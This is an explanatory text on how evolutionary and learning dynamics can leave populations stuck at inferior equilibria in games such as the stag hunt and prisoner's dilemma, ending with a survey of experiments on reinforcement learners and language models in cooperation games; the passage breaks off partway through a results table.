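A population can leave the equilibrium where it first settles, because players sometimes make mistakes or try something new. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models what happens when these changes never stop. A finite group keeps moving towards the strategy that currently earns more, but each player may also switch at random in every period. The group stays near one equilibrium until enough players switch at once to make the other equilibrium's strategy earn more, and the rest of the group then moves towards it.

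In a group of 20 playing the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, about 15 hare hunters must switch to stag before hunting stag gives the higher payoff, while about 5 stag hunters must switch to hare before hunting hare does. If each player errs independently in one period out of 20, at least 5 players err together about once in 390 periods, and at least 15 about once in 2.7 million billion. If a period lasts one second, the group abandons stag hunting after six or seven minutes on average and abandons hare hunting after more than 80 million years.

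As errors become rarer, the difference grows, and the group spends almost all its time in the equilibrium that takes more errors to leave, which is called stochastically stable. Mailath and his co-authors prove that in a symmetric two-player game with two strategies and two equilibria of this kind, the risk-dominant one is stochastically stable. The economist H. Peyton Young reached a similar result the same year in *The Evolution of Conventions*, for players who respond to a sample of recent play. So if hares are worth 3, errors lead the group away from the outcome that everyone prefers.

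The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives the opposite result. A group of 20 at *w* = 0.9 needs only two or three errors to leave constant defection but about eighteen to leave tit for tat, so it spends nearly all its time cooperating. More generally, if these are the only two strategies, tit for tat needs at most a third of the population to spread whenever games are long enough for it to be an equilibrium. This makes it risk dominant as well as better for everyone. However, this calculation leaves out unconditional cooperators, which can drift into a tit-for-tat population and make it vulnerable to defectors.

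One further assumption behind the stag hunt result is that errors are equally common in both states. If stag hunters erred only once in 8,000 periods while hare hunters still erred once in 20, the group would be about equally likely to leave either equilibrium, because 1/8,000 is the cube of 1/20, so five errors at a rate of 1/8,000 are as improbable as fifteen at 1/20. Error rates could differ in this way if players experiment less when they are doing well.

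Another assumption is that the group has enough time. With 200 players, about 50 must err together to end stag hunting. If each player errs once in 20 periods on average and each period lasts one second, that would take far longer than the age of the universe. So in a large population, the starting point matters more than stochastic stability does.

The model also assumes that players reliably move to whichever strategy earns more. If they often misjudge which one does, a single error followed by a run of misjudgements may carry the group out of a basin. A different equilibrium can then be stochastically stable.

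### Dividing a cake

An inferior equilibrium can also be unfair. Brian Skyrms shows this in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996) with a game in which two players each demand a share of a cake without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

Suppose players can demand 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. If everyone demands half, everyone gets half, and nobody gains by changing. But a population split equally between modest players, who demand 1/3, and greedy players, who demand 2/3, is also stable. Modest players always get 1/3. Greedy players get 2/3 from modest players and nothing from each other, which also averages 1/3. A newcomer who demands half gets it from modest players but gets nothing from greedy ones, for an average of only 1/4.

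The mix also corrects itself. If greedy players become more common, they meet each other more often, so their average payoff drops below 1/3 and their numbers fall. If they become rarer, they earn more and spread.

Everyone in this population averages 1/3 of a cake, although they could all have 1/2. Greedy pairs waste the whole cake, and modest pairs leave a third of it uneaten. When a greedy player meets a modest one, they use the whole cake, but the greedy player gets twice as much. Over many meetings both types get the same amount, so only the individual divisions are unfair.

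An unequal split would last if players could recognise each other by some label. Suppose players with red hats demand 2/3 of the cake when they meet players with blue hats, who demand 1/3. Neither side gains by changing its demand alone, and no cake is wasted in these meetings. The split therefore passes Pareto's test, although the red hats always get twice as much.

Whether a population without labels reaches the equal division depends on where it starts:

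- If a third of the players make each demand, the greedy ones earn 2/9 and the others earn 1/3. The greedy players decline, and those who demand half then pull ahead of the modest players and take over.
- If 50 per cent are modest, 40 per cent greedy and 10 per cent demand half, the last group earns only 0.3 while the others earn 1/3. The players who demand half die out.

Skyrms simulated populations dividing a ten-slice cake, starting from many random mixes of demands. About 62 per cent ended at the fair rule, with everyone demanding half. Most of the others ended with some players demanding six slices and the rest demanding four. In that mix, each player averages four slices, a fifth less than the five they would get under the fair rule.

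In the version with three demands, rare errors lead towards the better equilibrium, equal division, whereas in the stag hunt they lead away from it. In an evenly split group of 60, demanding half becomes the best choice once just over 10 greedy players switch to it. Equal division is upset only if more than 20 players become greedy at the same time.

### Axelrod's search through 10²¹ strategies

So far, every strategy has been available from the start, and the difficulty has been that players needed to change together. A search that builds new strategies in small steps can also fail by stopping at a true local optimum. Axelrod (1987), in *Evolving New Strategies*, reports an unusually clear case.

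He considered strategies that remember the last three rounds. A string of 64 letters, C or D, gives the reply to each of the 64 possible histories. Six more letters specify three imaginary rounds that the strategy treats as its history when the game begins. There are 2⁷⁰ such 70-letter strings, or about 10²¹.

To search among them, he used a genetic algorithm, a method that the computer scientist John Holland modelled on biological reproduction. Each run worked as follows:

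1. The computer generates 20 random strings.
2. Each string plays a game of 151 moves against each of eight programs from the second tournament. Axelrod used these eight because a program's scores against them accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in tournament scores.
3. A string with an average score gets one mating. A string one standard deviation above the average gets two, and a string one standard deviation below gets none.
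4. Each pair of parents produces two offspring, which combine part of one parent's string with part of the other's. On average, one random letter changes in every two offspring.
5. The new strings replace the old ones, and the cycle repeats for 50 generations.

A run therefore tested at most 1,000 of the 10²¹ strategies. Axelrod did 40 runs, and most produced strategies very close to tit for tat. These strategies kept cooperating after mutual cooperation, retaliated against unprovoked defection and accepted apologies. They made the same choice as tit for tat 95 per cent of the time and scored about as well.

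In 11 of the 40 runs, the median strategy did substantially better than tit for tat, which scored 428 points against the eight programs when they were weighted to represent the whole tournament. Axelrod counted a median of at least 450 as substantially better, and unbroken cooperation would have scored 453. These strategies always defected on the first move and sometimes on the second, then used the partner's response to choose their next moves. They moved to cooperation with most of the partners they couldn't exploit, and exploited one that they could.

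The other runs had trouble getting there because defecting first lowers a strategy's score until the strategy can also apologise. Suppose a string plays tit for tat against a partner who does the same. Both cooperate throughout, and the string scores 453 points. If a mutation changes only its first move to a defection, the two players take turns defecting and its score falls to 380. If a second mutation makes it accept the partner's retaliation and go on cooperating, it scores 452. Together, the two changes lower the score by only one point and reveal something about the partner, which the string could use if it could also exploit weak opponents. But selection will usually remove the first change before the others arrive.

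Axelrod himself concludes that once a population had moved towards reciprocity, it could "easily become trapped in a local maxima". He had not expected any strategy to do much better than tit for tat in this setting, and he discovered that some could only because he ran the program so many times. A single run would have had nearly a three in four chance of missing the better strategies.

The way strings reproduced also made a difference. In 40 further runs, each offspring had a single parent, and only 5 of those runs produced a median strategy substantially better than tit for tat. Combining two parents can bring several useful changes together in one step.

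Axelrod also warns against assuming that a feature is useful because a whole population shares it. Some letters in the string set the move for histories that hardly ever occurred, and they spread only because successful ancestors happened to carry them. The six letters for the imaginary opening history became fixed early in each run but differed between runs. Which letters they were mattered much less than that they stayed the same while the rest of the string adapted to them. A designer who derives a moral rule from an evolved population may therefore mistake a feature that spread by chance for a moral principle.

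This experiment is better evidence than Leben's example of warring tribes that a search can get trapped at an inferior rule, because there was a better rule and most runs failed to reach it. But that rule was better only at scoring points against eight fixed opponents, one of which the winners exploited. Axelrod doubts that the winning strategies would do well elsewhere, and he notes that in a population where more successful strategies become more common, they would gradually eliminate the opponent they depended on. The runs that got stuck had stopped at reciprocity, which someone trying to build a moral machine might well prefer.

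### Learners that settle for enough

A satisficing learner deliberately stops searching, yet in the prisoner's dilemma it can do much better than a learner that always looks for more.

Suppose each of two players repeats its last action if the payoff reached its aspiration level, and otherwise switches with probability 1/2. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, their behaviour depends on that level:

| Aspiration level | After mutual cooperation (3 each) | After one-sided defection (5 and 0) | After mutual defection (1 each) | Where they settle |
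|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | Both repeat | The victim may switch | Both repeat | Either mutual outcome |
| Between 1 and 3 | Both repeat | The victim may switch | Both may switch | Mutual cooperation |
| Between 3 and 5 | Both may switch | The victim may switch | Both may switch | Nowhere |

With an aspiration level of 2, players who begin by defecting reach mutual cooperation after eight rounds on average. Two players who each calculated the best reply to the other's last move would always defect and earn 1 point a round. The satisficers do better because they keep searching when mutual defection earns them 1 point, which is below their aspiration level, and stop when mutual cooperation earns them 3.

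With an aspiration level of 0.5, players also accept mutual defection, and errors make that outcome more likely. If one of two cooperating players defects by mistake, it gets 5 points and keeps defecting, while the other gets 0 and eventually defects too. If one of two defecting players cooperates by mistake, it gets 0 and goes back to defecting, so cooperation returns only when both err in the same round. If each player errs once in 100 rounds on average, an error disrupts mutual cooperation about every 50 rounds, but simultaneous errors end mutual defection only about every 10,000 rounds.

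Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, find the same pattern in learners that adjust more gradually. Each learner cooperates with some probability, and becomes more likely to repeat its last action if the payoff was above its aspiration level and less likely if it was below. In one of their examples, the payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0, the aspiration level was 0.5, and both learners began with a 90 per cent chance of cooperating. Without errors, about 70 per cent of pairs ended in mutual cooperation and 30 per cent in mutual defection. With small errors, their simulations suggest that only mutual defection is stochastically stable.

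At an aspiration level of 2, the same learners always end up cooperating if they make no errors, but this may take a very long time. How long depends on the learning rate, which sets how far one payoff changes the probability of cooperating. If that probability starts at 50 per cent, one round of mutual cooperation raises it to 62.5 per cent at a rate of 1/2, but only to 51.6 per cent at a rate of 1/16. Learners with the higher rate were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds, while those with the lower rate were still cooperating only about 37 per cent of the time after more than two million.

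When learners cooperate 37 per cent of the time, the pushes towards cooperation and defection cancel out on average, and slow learners need a long lucky run of mutual cooperation to escape. Until then, they earn about 1.7 points a round instead of the 3 they would earn from mutual cooperation. They eventually escape, but can still appear permanently stuck after a million rounds.

Ray, Karandikar and colleagues (1998) let players adjust their aspiration levels towards the payoffs they receive, instead of fixing the levels in advance. Occasional random shocks, called trembles, also change the levels. They prove that if aspirations change slowly enough and trembles are rare enough, both players eventually cooperate most of the time. Suppose mutual defection has brought both aspirations down to 1. A tremble that raises one player's aspiration makes that player dissatisfied and starts a search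 that can end in cooperation. A tremble can also interrupt cooperation, but players used to 3 points will not accept 1, so they keep searching until they cooperate again.

Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games*, show that without trembles, such learners can settle on either Pareto-efficient outcomes or certain Nash equilibria of the single round, depending on their initial aspirations. Mutual defection is one of those equilibria. Players who expect almost nothing and begin by defecting will be satisfied with it from the first round.

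### Starting high and lowering slowly

*Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma* (Stimpson and Goodrich, 2003) turns this idea into an algorithm for groups of learning programs. Each program divides a number of units between a selfish goal and a group goal. It repeats its choice if the payoff meets its aspiration and otherwise picks a new one at random. After every round, its aspiration moves a small step towards the latest payoff. The algorithm doesn't require advance information about the payoffs or any information about the other programs' choices.

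In one version with two programs and a single unit each, mutual cooperation gives each program 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. A lone defector gets 1.25 and the other program loses 0.25. If both aspirations start between 1.5 and 2, no payoff is high enough to satisfy either program at first. Once the aspirations fall below 1.25, a lone defector is satisfied, but not for long, because the other program keeps changing its choice. When the aspirations reach 1, mutual cooperation satisfies both programs, and mutual defection still satisfies neither. If the aspirations fall slowly, the programs have plenty of time to reach mutual cooperation before a lower payoff would satisfy them.

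In simulations with two programs, the algorithm usually led to full or nearly full cooperation. Stimpson and Goodrich compared it with Q-learning, a standard method in which a program estimates the long-term value of each action and tends to choose the one with the highest estimate. Most groups of Q-learners ended in mutual defection, and they learned to cooperate only occasionally. The Q-learners therefore received lower payoffs, even though they did more to maximise them.

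The satisficing programs were also hard to exploit. The best reply to partners who contribute nothing is to contribute nothing, and Stimpson and Goodrich derive a lower limit on the chance that a satisficing program learns to do this. For a program with eleven possible contributions, the chance is at least 59 per cent if its aspiration moves 1 per cent of the way towards each new payoff. If the aspiration moves only 0.1 per cent of the way, the chance is above 99.9 per cent, but learning takes about ten times as long.

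Larger groups did worse. With ten programs and a moderate number of choices, the average payoff fell towards half of what full cooperation would have brought. With more players and choices, there are more outcomes that everyone will accept even though a better one exists. Crandall and Goodrich's follow-up, *Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing*, argues that the algorithm is likely to reach outcomes that leave little room for Pareto improvements.

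An aspiration can also be too high. In *Win-Stay-Lose-Learn Promotes Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2012), players consider copying a neighbour only if they are dissatisfied with their own payoff. Intermediate aspirations led to almost complete cooperation, but very high ones removed nearly all of the benefit.

Satisficing does not ensure fairness. Napel (2002), in *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame*, studied a simplified game in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Satisficing players learned to avoid waste in the long run, but the process did not favour any particular division. Two programs can both accept an arrangement that gives one of them most of the gains.

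### When the claim holds

The claim that bottom-up methods tend to get stuck is therefore too general. It holds for a stag hunt in which the safe option is nearly as good as the risky one, and for learners that begin with very low aspirations. It also holds for a search through complex strategies when an improvement requires several changes at once and each is harmful on its own.

The tendency to stop at an inferior rule is much weaker in long repeated games. Axelrod tested this in a second experiment, in which the 20 evolving strategies played each other instead of the eight fixed programs. In a typical run, defection spread at first because few of the random strategies responded to what their partners did, and defecting scores higher against an unresponsive partner. Scores fell as more players defected. After ten or twenty generations, some strategies had begun to cooperate with partners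 that cooperated. These strategies earned high scores with each other and spread through the population.

If Axelrod had stopped his simulation at generation ten, the population would have seemed stuck in defection. He stopped at generation fifty, when cooperation was well established, but this was too soon to show that it would last. In García and van Veelen's much longer simulations, cooperation repeatedly collapsed and recovered. Anyone who claims that a process is stuck, or that it has succeeded, therefore has to specify the time allowed.

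## What learning agents and language models do in these games

Axelrod's evolved strategies were strings of 70 letters, and each of Stimpson and Goodrich's satisficing programs adjusted little more than an aspiration level. Many systems companies build now are large language models, which are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of human text, including text about the prisoner's dilemma.

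Researchers have tested many learning agents and language models in cooperation games, but most of the results reveal little about whether players get stuck at a local optimum. An experiment can show this only if learning or selection changes how the players behave and the experimenters know of a better outcome to compare with the one they observe. A language model that defects because of how its instructions are worded isn't stuck at a local optimum, because it never searched for a strategy.

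### Learning agents before language models

Research on learning agents in these games builds on reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to increase the rewards it receives. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) applies this method to dilemmas that unfold over many moves, as in a video game. The agents begin by cooperating, try to avoid being exploited, and try to return to mutual cooperation after it breaks down. Lerer and Peysakhovich showed in theory and in experiments that such agents can maintain cooperation. The designers chose this strategy, which closely resembles Axelrod's advice, and the agents only learned how to carry it out.

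Peysakhovich and Lerer also studied stag hunts, where ordinary reinforcement learners often settle for the safe option. They found that a group was more likely to reach the good outcome if just one agent also cared about its partners' rewards. The payoffs of 4, 3 and 0 from the stag hunt above show why. Suppose an agent counts its partner's points as its own, and the partner hunts stag with probability *x*. The agent then expects

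stag: 8*x* + 3(1 − *x*) = 3 + 5*x*

hare: 3*x* + 6(1 − *x*) = 6 − 3*x*.

For an agent that cares about its partner, hunting stag is better once *x* exceeds 3/8, half the selfish agent's threshold of 3/4. Changing what one player wants in this way is one remedy for an inferior equilibrium.

S#, an algorithm that Jacob Crandall and colleagues published in 2018, combines reinforcement learning with short messages to the other player. In a range of repeated two-player games, it cooperated with people about as well as people cooperate with each other. Stenseke built "virtuous" agents for a game in which players can ruin a shared resource. He gave them dispositions that changed with experience and a reward that represented a good life, and they learned to deal with the game's cooperation problems. In all this work, the designers built in a cooperative strategy, a way of communicating or a moral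 aim. The results therefore show that learning agents can cooperate, but give little support to the idea that cooperation emerges from self-interest alone.

### Rewards with moral content

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) varied the moral aims of learning agents in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They think bottom-up learning may suit the study of machine ethics better than constraints drawn from any single moral theory. They based some agents' rewards on consequences and others' on norms or virtues, and paired the agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a volunteer's dilemma, in which somebody has to make a sacrifice for the benefit of all.

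The table uses simplified versions of such rewards and the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 to show how a pairing can end in cooperation or exploitation. The equality reward is 1 when both players earn the same and 0 when one of them gets everything.

| Learner's reward | Best move if the partner cooperates | Best move if the partner defects | Paired with a selfish learner | Paired with its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
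| Sum of both payoffs | Cooperate | Cooperate | Suffers exploitation | Mutual cooperation |
| A fine for defecting after the partner has cooperated | Cooperate | Either | Sometimes suffers exploitation | Mutual cooperation, once both happen to cooperate |
| Equality of payoffs | Cooperate | Defect | Mutual defection, unless the selfish learner looks ahead | Either mutual outcome |

Two learners that value equality may defect forever, because earning 1 point each is as equal as earning 3 each. A better search wouldn't get them to 3 points each, because that outcome wouldn't increase their reward.

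*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) reports that certain types of moral agent also steer selfish agents towards more cooperation. The equality learner, for example, could do this by answering defection with defection, which makes cooperation more rewarding for any partner that thinks more than one round ahead.

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, the same researchers, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), fine-tuned (further trained) a small language model, Gemma2-2b, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They rewarded it either for the points it earned, for good consequences or for following a norm. They trained it with five random seeds and tested it on four other games. Some moral strategies carried over to several of these games. Moral training could also remove a selfish strategy that the model had learned earlier.

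When the model was rewarded only for its own points, it learned to defect against tit for tat. In a long game this is a mistake, because cooperating earns more. This result is relevant to the risk of getting stuck, because the model could change its behaviour and a better reply is known.

It is less clear why the learners defect. A training method that credits each move only with the points from that round will favour defection, because defection always scores more within a round. A learner trained this way would have solved the problem it was given, and the fault would lie in how the designers assigned the rewards. Showing that the learner was stuck in a local optimum would require evidence that the training valued later rounds and still failed to find cooperation.

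Another way to fine-tune a model is to train it on answers calculated in advance from a theory. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) does this with GPT-4o in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first and the other sees the move. One version is trained on the choices of a purely selfish player, and the other on those of *homo moralis*, a type from behavioural economics that considers both its own payoff and what would happen if everyone acted as it does. This resembles Leben's idea of a learning system whose outputs match a principle its designers chose. The model doesn't have to find a good strategy by trial and error, but it picks up any oddities in the theory.

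In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, *Homo moralis* gives weight *k* to what it would earn if both players made its move, and weight 1 − *k* to what it actually earns. Against a cooperator, cooperation is worth 3 and defection 5 − 4*k*, so it cooperates only if *k* is above 1/2. Against a defector, cooperation is worth 3*k* and defection 1, so it cooperates only if *k* is above 1/3. At *k* = 0.4 it therefore cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators, the reverse of tit for tat.

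Moral training in a game is of little use if it changes behaviour only in that game. The four games in the Gemma experiment closely resemble the one the model trained on. *Pedagogical Games* sets a harder test by measuring behaviour in unrelated interactive settings. Fine-tuning on purely numerical games with no moral language reduced harmful actions in those settings by up to 35 per cent. The improvement appeared only after training on repeated public goods games that were suitably difficult for the model. Training on two-player reciprocity games did not carry over.

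That is a difficulty for a tradition built on tit for tat. One possible explanation is that a two-player game mainly teaches a model to respond to its partner's last move, which doesn't help where there is no such partner. In a public goods game, the model has to give up some of its own payoff to benefit several others, and that lesson applies more widely.

### When the moral choice pays less

In most experiments with language models, researchers describe a game in words and record the model's choices without training it further. Anything the model has learned about cooperation comes from its earlier training on human text and on human judgements of its answers.

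*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in this way, all from the first half of 2025 or earlier. The models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, described either in neutral terms or through one of three business stories. In one story, two companies that develop language models choose each month whether to respect their users' privacy. When 100 users are available, each company gets 50 if both respect privacy. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and its rival gets 25. If both violate it, a scandal reduces the market to 60 users and each gets 30.

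The other stories are about partners who have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully, and manufacturers who can use a cheaper but polluting formula. In the main experiment, the opponent either always cooperated or always defected. In some games, the model could be eliminated early if its payoff fell too low. Each model played each of the 32 combinations five times, for a total of 1,440 runs across all models. The scores below are the share of moral choices or, in the public goods game, the average share of its money that a model contributed.

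| Model | Neutral game | Moral story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

Every model behaved more morally when the game came with a story. GPT-4o's score rose by 48 percentage points, although self-interest still conflicted with cooperation. A strategy learned from the payoffs alone would not explain such a large change. The models were probably applying associations from human text, such as the idea that partners should honour contracts.

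Those associations don't follow the seriousness of the harm. Most models scored highest in the contract story, where cheating hurts only the other partner, and lowest in the privacy story, where it hurts outsiders. Backmann and colleagues suggest that this may be because the players are business partners in the contract story and competitors in the other two.

All nine models also scored lower when they risked elimination, and lower in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game. The difference between the games may be partly because a model can make a partial contribution to a public good but must either cooperate or defect in the dilemma.

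The opponents in the main experiment never changed their behaviour. Against a partner who always cooperates or always defects, the selfish move earns more in every round, so Qwen3's low morality score means it was playing nearly the best reply, not that it was stuck in defection. The payoff scores confirm this, because each model's payoff and morality scores add up to about 100 per cent (91.5 and 7.9 for Qwen3, 24.4 and 76.3 for GPT-4o-mini). The experiment measures how much payoff a model will give up to act morally, and it can't show that two players missed a better equilibrium.

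The researchers also had some of the models play each other in the pollution story. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained fairly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma, while DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 cooperated little with anyone. Two models playing each other could in principle reach a better outcome together, but a low score between untrained models only shows how they start out and doesn't show what they would learn to do.

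### How much the wording matters

To check whether the exact wording affected their results, Backmann and colleagues reworded the instructions for two set-ups in three ways each and tested them on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The morality scores changed by only 1.8 percentage points on average.

A newer experiment is much less reassuring. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had four models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, with 30 runs for each condition. Each model received a persona, a description of the kind of player it should be. The researchers kept the persona's strategic content the same but presented it as a plain statement, a fuller description or a table. In other conditions they changed the story around the game, or the format in which the model saw the earlier rounds. The table gives the largest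 difference in cooperation that each kind of change produced, in percentage points:

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Story around the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time when given the plain persona, but only 23.0 per cent when given the descriptive one. With the descriptive persona, each player lost about 1.5 points a round, half the score for mutual cooperation. Testing only one version would have made GPT-5.2 look like a reliable cooperator or a reliable defector, depending on the persona. The smaller numbers deserve less weight because some of them, including both of the lower figures for Gemini, could be due to chance.

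The effect also depended on the partner. Switching GPT-5.2 from the plain to the descriptive persona changed its cooperation by 27.1 points on average against four fixed programs, and by 75.2 points against a copy of itself. The effect was also larger against copies for Claude and Gemini, but smaller for DeepSeek.

Basins of attraction could plausibly explain the larger effects. Of the four fixed programs, only tit for tat responds to what its partner does. The others always cooperate, always defect or choose at random, so an early defection doesn't change their later moves. When two players respond to each other, an early difference can last the whole game. For example, if a change of wording makes both players defect in the first round and both then play tit for tat, they defect in all ten rounds.

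Language models can start in either basin, and the layout of the game's description may decide which. In every experiment with prompted models, including those that find cooperation, a result from one prompt is therefore evidence only about that model with that prompt until someone has tried several others.

### Selection among instructed agents

Some researchers add selection by letting successful agents multiply or letting others imitate them. The agents usually receive their moral character as an instruction, so the experiment tests which instruction spreads.

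Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, simulated a society of prehistoric hunter-gatherers whose members could hunt, share food, talk, rob, fight and have children. Each run started with eight agents, two of each of four types. Universal agents cared about everyone, reciprocal agents about those who cared in return, kin-focused agents about their family and selfish agents about themselves. Most of the work used GPT-5-mini. The table shows in how many runs each type still had living members after 80 steps:

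| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden from others | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Across all 20 runs, universal agents survived in 12, reciprocal agents in 10, kin-focused agents in 8 and selfish agents in 4. Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation is the main driver of survival and that selection strongly disfavours selfishness. The totals fit that conclusion, but in the baseline selfish agents survived as often as reciprocal ones. Zhou and colleagues also claim that universal agents lead when judging others is demanding, and they include the setting with less time to talk as an example. There, reciprocal agents survived in three runs and universal agents in two. With four runs per setting, a difference of one run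 could easily be luck.

The setting with hidden types is more interesting because Gauthier's constrained maximisers depend on recognising each other. In the simulation, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones and refused to work with them. Universal agents didn't need to judge who was selfish, and they survived in all four runs. The selfish agents soon revealed themselves by their aggression. Unconditional kindness may therefore be safer than it was in Danielson's tournaments, at least where cheats reveal themselves quickly.

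The results held up fairly well when the researchers changed the language model. Kin-focused agents were the dominant type in six of eight baseline runs with GPT-5-mini, seven of eight with Qwen-3.5 and five of eight with Kimi-K2.5. When the researchers reworded the prompts, an observer could still tell an agent's type from its behaviour about as well as before. This shows that the agents followed their instructions under different wordings, but not that the same types would survive.

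Children always inherited their parents' type and no new types could appear. Each type had only two founders, so early bad luck could eliminate a type for good. The researchers also didn't compare the final society with the best one these rules allow. The simulation therefore shows which of four human ideas about morality lasted longest in an invented environment, but not whether selection missed a better one.

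Punishment offers a clearer test of what language models add. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, used a game in which diners split the bill equally and choose between a budget meal and an expensive one. Eight agents, all running on Llama 3 70B, ate in two groups of four. Their instructions gave each of them one of four strategies:

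- Reluctant cooperators order the expensive meal until someone punishes them, and the budget meal from then on.
- Easy-going cooperators always order the budget meal and never punish.
- Punishers order the budget meal and punish those who don't.
- Moralists do the same, and also punish anyone who fails to punish.

After each meal, an agent could copy the strategy of another agent. If the other agent was ahead by *d* points, the chance of copying was 1/(1 + e^−*d*). That is 88 per cent for a lead of 2 points, 50 per cent for a tie and 12 per cent for a deficit of 2. The researchers ran six simulations of ten rounds, one for each combination of starting population and cost of punishment. The ratios compare the cost to the punished agent with the cost to the punisher:

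| Reluctant cooperators at the start | Costs left to the language model | 3 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | Reluctant cooperators took over | Moralists and punishers remained | Moralists took over |
| 3 of 8 | Reluctant cooperators dominated | Moralists took over | Moralists and punishers remained |

Cooperation won all four times when the researchers set the costs. When the model had to choose the costs itself, punishment was apparently too mild to stop defection from spreading. In a population of reluctant cooperators, nobody punishes, so those who have escaped punishment so far keep ordering the expensive meal. Once nobody defects, moralists and punishers earn the same, so each has an even chance of copying the other and their numbers drift. There was only one run per condition, so the differences between the 3-to-1 and 6-to-1 columns could easily be noise.

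The language model played a small part in this experiment. Its instructions specified the strategies, which it followed correctly every time, and a formula determined who copied whom. The experiment also follows a model from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1992 article *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. As "anything else" in the title suggests, moralists could enforce expensive meals as effectively as cheap ones.

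Language models behave differently when they have no instructions to punish. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four players receive 20 tokens per round, and every token they put into a shared pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of them. Each player ends the round with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. Human players sustained their contributions when they could pay to punish each other. Among the language models, the option to punish slightly reduced contributions. So when a simulation with language models matches a theory of punishment, the match may depend on whether the researchers wrote the theory into the prompts.

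### Experiments with a known better outcome

A few studies compare the models' behaviour with an outcome known to be better. The simplest case is the stag hunt. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) found that cooperation among language models in a four-player version rose from zero without communication to 48.3 per cent when each could send a single word before choosing. The words didn't change the payoffs and nobody had to keep a promise, so the models must already have been able to hunt stag together. This is good evidence that they had settled into an inferior equilibrium, and that a little communication can partly move them out of it.

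Madmoun and Lahlou also tried to teach cooperation through a series of increasingly complex games. In a repeated public goods game with punishment, the lessons reduced the models' payoffs by 27.4 per cent. More practice in games doesn't guarantee a better outcome, and the choice of lessons matters a great deal.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) compares small models before and after optimisation, and scores them against the best play in each game. One of its methods, GEPA, repeatedly rewrites a model's prompt and keeps the versions that work. For Qwen3-4B the scores changed as follows:

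| Game | Best play before | Best play after GEPA | Welfare before | Welfare after GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | 0% | 64.1% | 66.6% | 91.9% |
| Stag hunt | 83.3% | 100% | 53.4% | 59.6% |
| Public good with a threshold | 0% | 99.0% | 72.7% | 99.7% |
| Trust game | 12.8% | 100% | 93.5% | 60.1% |

In the public goods game, which requires a minimum number of contributors, the search found almost exactly the right number, so it clearly wasn't trapped at a solution that was only good enough. In the trust game, where one player hands over money and relies on the other to return some, the model reached a perfect score for best play, but welfare fell by about a third. Anyone who claims that a method found or missed the optimum therefore has to specify what the optimum maximises.

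*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which studied whole populations. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games and translate them into code. Half the instructions called for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group. The researchers collected 9,216 strategies and had them play 20-round games in groups of up to 256.

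The rules of the three games fix the best possible result in advance. These are the average points per player over 20 rounds:

| Game | Best possible result | Everyone defects |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods: contributions double and everyone shares them | 40 | 20 |
| Collective risk: disaster strikes unless half the group contributes | 50 | 20 |
| Common pool: a shared stock regrows unless players take too much | 42 | 4 |

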